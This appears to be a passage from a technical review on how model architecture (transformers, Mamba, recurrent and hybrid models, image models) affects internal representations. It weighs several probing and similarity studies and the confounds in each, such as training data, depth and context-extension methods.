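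In the suite's comparison of gender bias, encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders did. Some of this difference could come from the test method, because the encoders filled in a masked pronoun, while the decoders' choice was whichever complete sentence they assigned the highest probability.

These experiments all measured the models' answers rather than their activations. The Ettin models would suit a probing study well, because Weller and colleagues released the training data in order, along with more than 200 checkpoints per model. Researchers could probe an encoder and a decoder trained on exactly the same text. Both would have been trained on some instruction data, since the Flan collection made up about 1% of the first training phase and 5% of the last.

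### Agreement between Mamba and four transformers

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared the base version of Mamba-1.4B with four base transformers of similar size: Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens and found the other text with the closest activations. They then counted how often two models picked the same neighbor. Chance agreement was 0.6%, and they repeated the test on a second set of texts:

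| Last layer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 38.8% | 47.4% |
| Mamba and a transformer | 23.0% | 30.6% |

Three-quarters of the way through the network, the two kinds of pair differed by less than two percentage points. Comparing only the last layers would therefore make Mamba look much more unusual than comparing slightly earlier layers would.

Training data probably doesn't explain the gap at the last layer. All four pairs with Mamba agreed less than any pair of transformers. So Pythia agreed more with transformers trained on other data than with Mamba, even though Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. This is some of the better evidence that architecture has an effect.

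However, the study has only one state-space model, Mamba. All four weak pairs include it, so the four results are not independent, and any single unusual network would produce the same pattern. Averaging over tokens may also put Mamba at a disadvantage, since its last-token activations separated the categories of text better than its averages did.

The differences at the last layer may also lie largely in how the models arrange similar information. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's, the map between Mamba and SmolLM2 performed best, correctly matching 97% of held-out texts. They also found that Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo reorganize their activations sharply at the last layer, in partly similar ways. Mamba's activations change much less there, but those of Qwen, which is a transformer, change even less.

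### Token diversity in twenty-one models

Hoang and colleagues compared six transformers, nine state-space and related recurrent models, and six hybrids that combine recurrence with attention. They computed the effective rank of the activations across the tokens of a single text, then divided the rank at the last layer by the highest rank at any layer.

On average, transformers kept 87% of their peak rank, recurrent models 55% and hybrids 56%. Grouping the models by pretraining data gives a more precise picture:

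| Models | Pretraining data | Peak rank kept at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo and Pythia (transformers) | The Pile | 90–97% |
| Mamba and Mamba-2 (state-space) | The Pile | 30–36% |
| Mamba-2 with attention (hybrid) | The Pile | 29% |
| DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | Other | 92–93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (transformer) | Other | 63% |

Among models trained on the Pile, every Mamba model loses more of its rank than any transformer does, which makes an effect of architecture more likely. But the DeltaNet models keep about as much of their rank as the transformers do, so recurrence itself doesn't cause the loss. Adding attention to Mamba-2 didn't prevent the loss. The result supports a claim only about the Mamba designs, not about state-space or recurrent models in general.

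The architecture also doesn't produce this pattern without training. Hoang and colleagues replaced many of each model's weights with random ones and again measured the rank at the last layer as a share of the maximum possible. With one method of choosing the random weights, transformers averaged 0.10 and recurrent models 0.66, compared with 0.42 and 0.27 for the trained models. Recurrent models also averaged higher than transformers with two other methods. Training therefore reversed the difference between the groups, so the final gap comes from how each design responds to training.

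Hoang and colleagues also trained probes to find where an answer was in a long prompt. The prompt listed 35 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The probe used the last token to predict that pair's position. For pairs in the middle of the list, accuracy at the best layer averaged 88% in transformers, 98% in hybrids and 41% in recurrent models. Guessing would give 9%.

The most closely matched models in this test are Mamba-2 and its version with attention, which have the same depth, similar size and the same pretraining data. Across all positions, probe accuracy at the last layer was 55% for Mamba-2 and 91% for the version with attention. This is good evidence that attention makes the location easier to decode from the last token, though the information might still be in Mamba-2's recurrent state, which the probe didn't read. However, GPT-Neo-2.7B, a transformer, scored only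 61%.

### Differences that remain

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in training history as well as architecture. The transformer group includes one tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without it, the group's average probe accuracy at the last layer falls from 78% to 73%, still far above the recurrent models' 50%, so the tuned model doesn't account for the gap.

Depth is harder to separate from architecture. Hoang and colleagues also measured how smoothly activations change from one layer to the next, relative to their total change across the network. The recurrent models were smoother on average, but deeper networks tend to be smoother whatever their architecture. Among networks with 24 layers, the recurrent models were still smoother (0.24–0.26, against 0.29–0.32 for transformers; lower is smoother). But of these models, only the two transformers were trained on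 the Pile. The Mamba models trained on the Pile have 48 or 64 layers, so the comparison can match depth or training data, but not both.

The choice of activations can affect probe results as much as the choice of model. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) probed Mamba-130M and RoBERTa-base, an encoder of similar size, for whether sentences were grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaging activations over tokens gave 0.253 for Mamba and 0.475 for RoBERTa. Using RoBERTa's special sentence token instead lowered its score to 0.265, close to Mamba's.

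Reading Mamba's recurrent state directly didn't help. After Wagh and Singh averaged the final state down to a shorter vector, the vectors for unrelated sentences were almost identical, and the probe gave every sentence the same label. The averaging may have removed useful information. Wagh and Singh attribute RoBERTa's advantage to its pretraining objective, but the two models also differ in architecture and data, so the experiment can't show which of the three differences caused it.

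### Image models

Image models allow a broader comparison because developers have trained similar architectures with several kinds of objective, but two studies seem to disagree about whether objective or architecture matters more. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 image models on 23 datasets and tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. This consistency depended mainly on the training objective and hardly on architecture. Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, found that architecture was the best predictor of similarity, with transformers forming one cluster and convolutional networks another. Consistency and similarity are different quantities, since two models with a CKA of 0.2 on every dataset would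 be consistent but not similar. That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Ciernik and colleagues also saw clusters by objective and no obvious ones by architecture. Neither study separates the causes completely. In Ciernik and colleagues' study, objective overlaps with training data, since only the models trained on images with captions used the largest datasets. In Sirikova and Chan's, the transformers had several kinds of objective, but the convolutional networks didn't cover the same range.

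### One training recipe for two architectures

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two architectures nearly the same pretraining and post-training. They started from the design of Olmo 3 7B, in which three-quarters of the attention layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens with largely the same settings as Olmo 3.

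The hybrid also went through part of Olmo 3's post-training: supervised tuning on long reasoning traces, supervised tuning on instructions, and DPO. The data for the last two stages were identical to Olmo 3's, while the reasoning stage included some new examples of tool use. Each architecture therefore has a matched pair of models, from before and after post-training, and the recipe is nearly the same for both architectures. A clear difference in how post-training changes the two would suggest that the architecture influences its effects.

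Merrill and colleagues compare benchmark scores, not internal representations, but even these show that a gap between architectures can change during training. The table gives the hybrid's lead over the transformer in percentage points, before any post-training:

| Benchmark group | After pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Math | +3.7 | +1.4 |
| Code | −2.5 | +0.8 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | +3.4 | +3.6 |
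| Multiple choice, other subjects | +3.6 | +3.1 |
| Question answering | −1.7 | +2.3 |

The hybrid trailed on code and question answering after pretraining but led on both after mid-training. The architecture may not have caused this reversal, because Merrill and colleagues also changed the mid-training for the hybrid. They used a slightly different data mixture, doubled the batch size, and merged the results of two runs.

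The two models also differ in how they were extended to long texts. The hybrid dropped its rotary position encoding, which marks where each token is in the text, while Olmo 3 kept its own. On a test with texts of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored 76.9 when it was extended with Olmo 3's method, so more than half of its 14-point lead came from the extension method. A probing study of the released models would also mix the effects of architecture and extension method, since position encoding can affect activations at every attention layer.

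Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and optimizer settings, changing only the architecture. At the largest size, the average prediction error (in bits per byte, where lower is better) was 0.682 for the transformer, 0.677 for a pure Gated DeltaNet model, 0.669 for the hybrid and 0.718 for Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are both recurrent, but they differed from each other more than Gated DeltaNet differed from the transformer. Hoang and colleagues found a similar split in effective rank, which is another reason not to treat recurrent models as one group. The models Merrill and colleagues trained had no post-training, so they can isolate how architecture affects a base model but not how it changes the effect of post-training.

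Models trained on the same amount of data can also differ in how much they have learned. The 7B hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer tokens. If a probe detected a property more clearly in the hybrid after the same number of tokens, the cause could be faster learning rather than a lasting difference in how the two designs represent text. Comparing checkpoints matched on prediction error, as well as checkpoints matched on token count, would help distinguish these explanations. A small gap could still come from chance differences between runs, because there is only one 7B pretraining run of each architecture.
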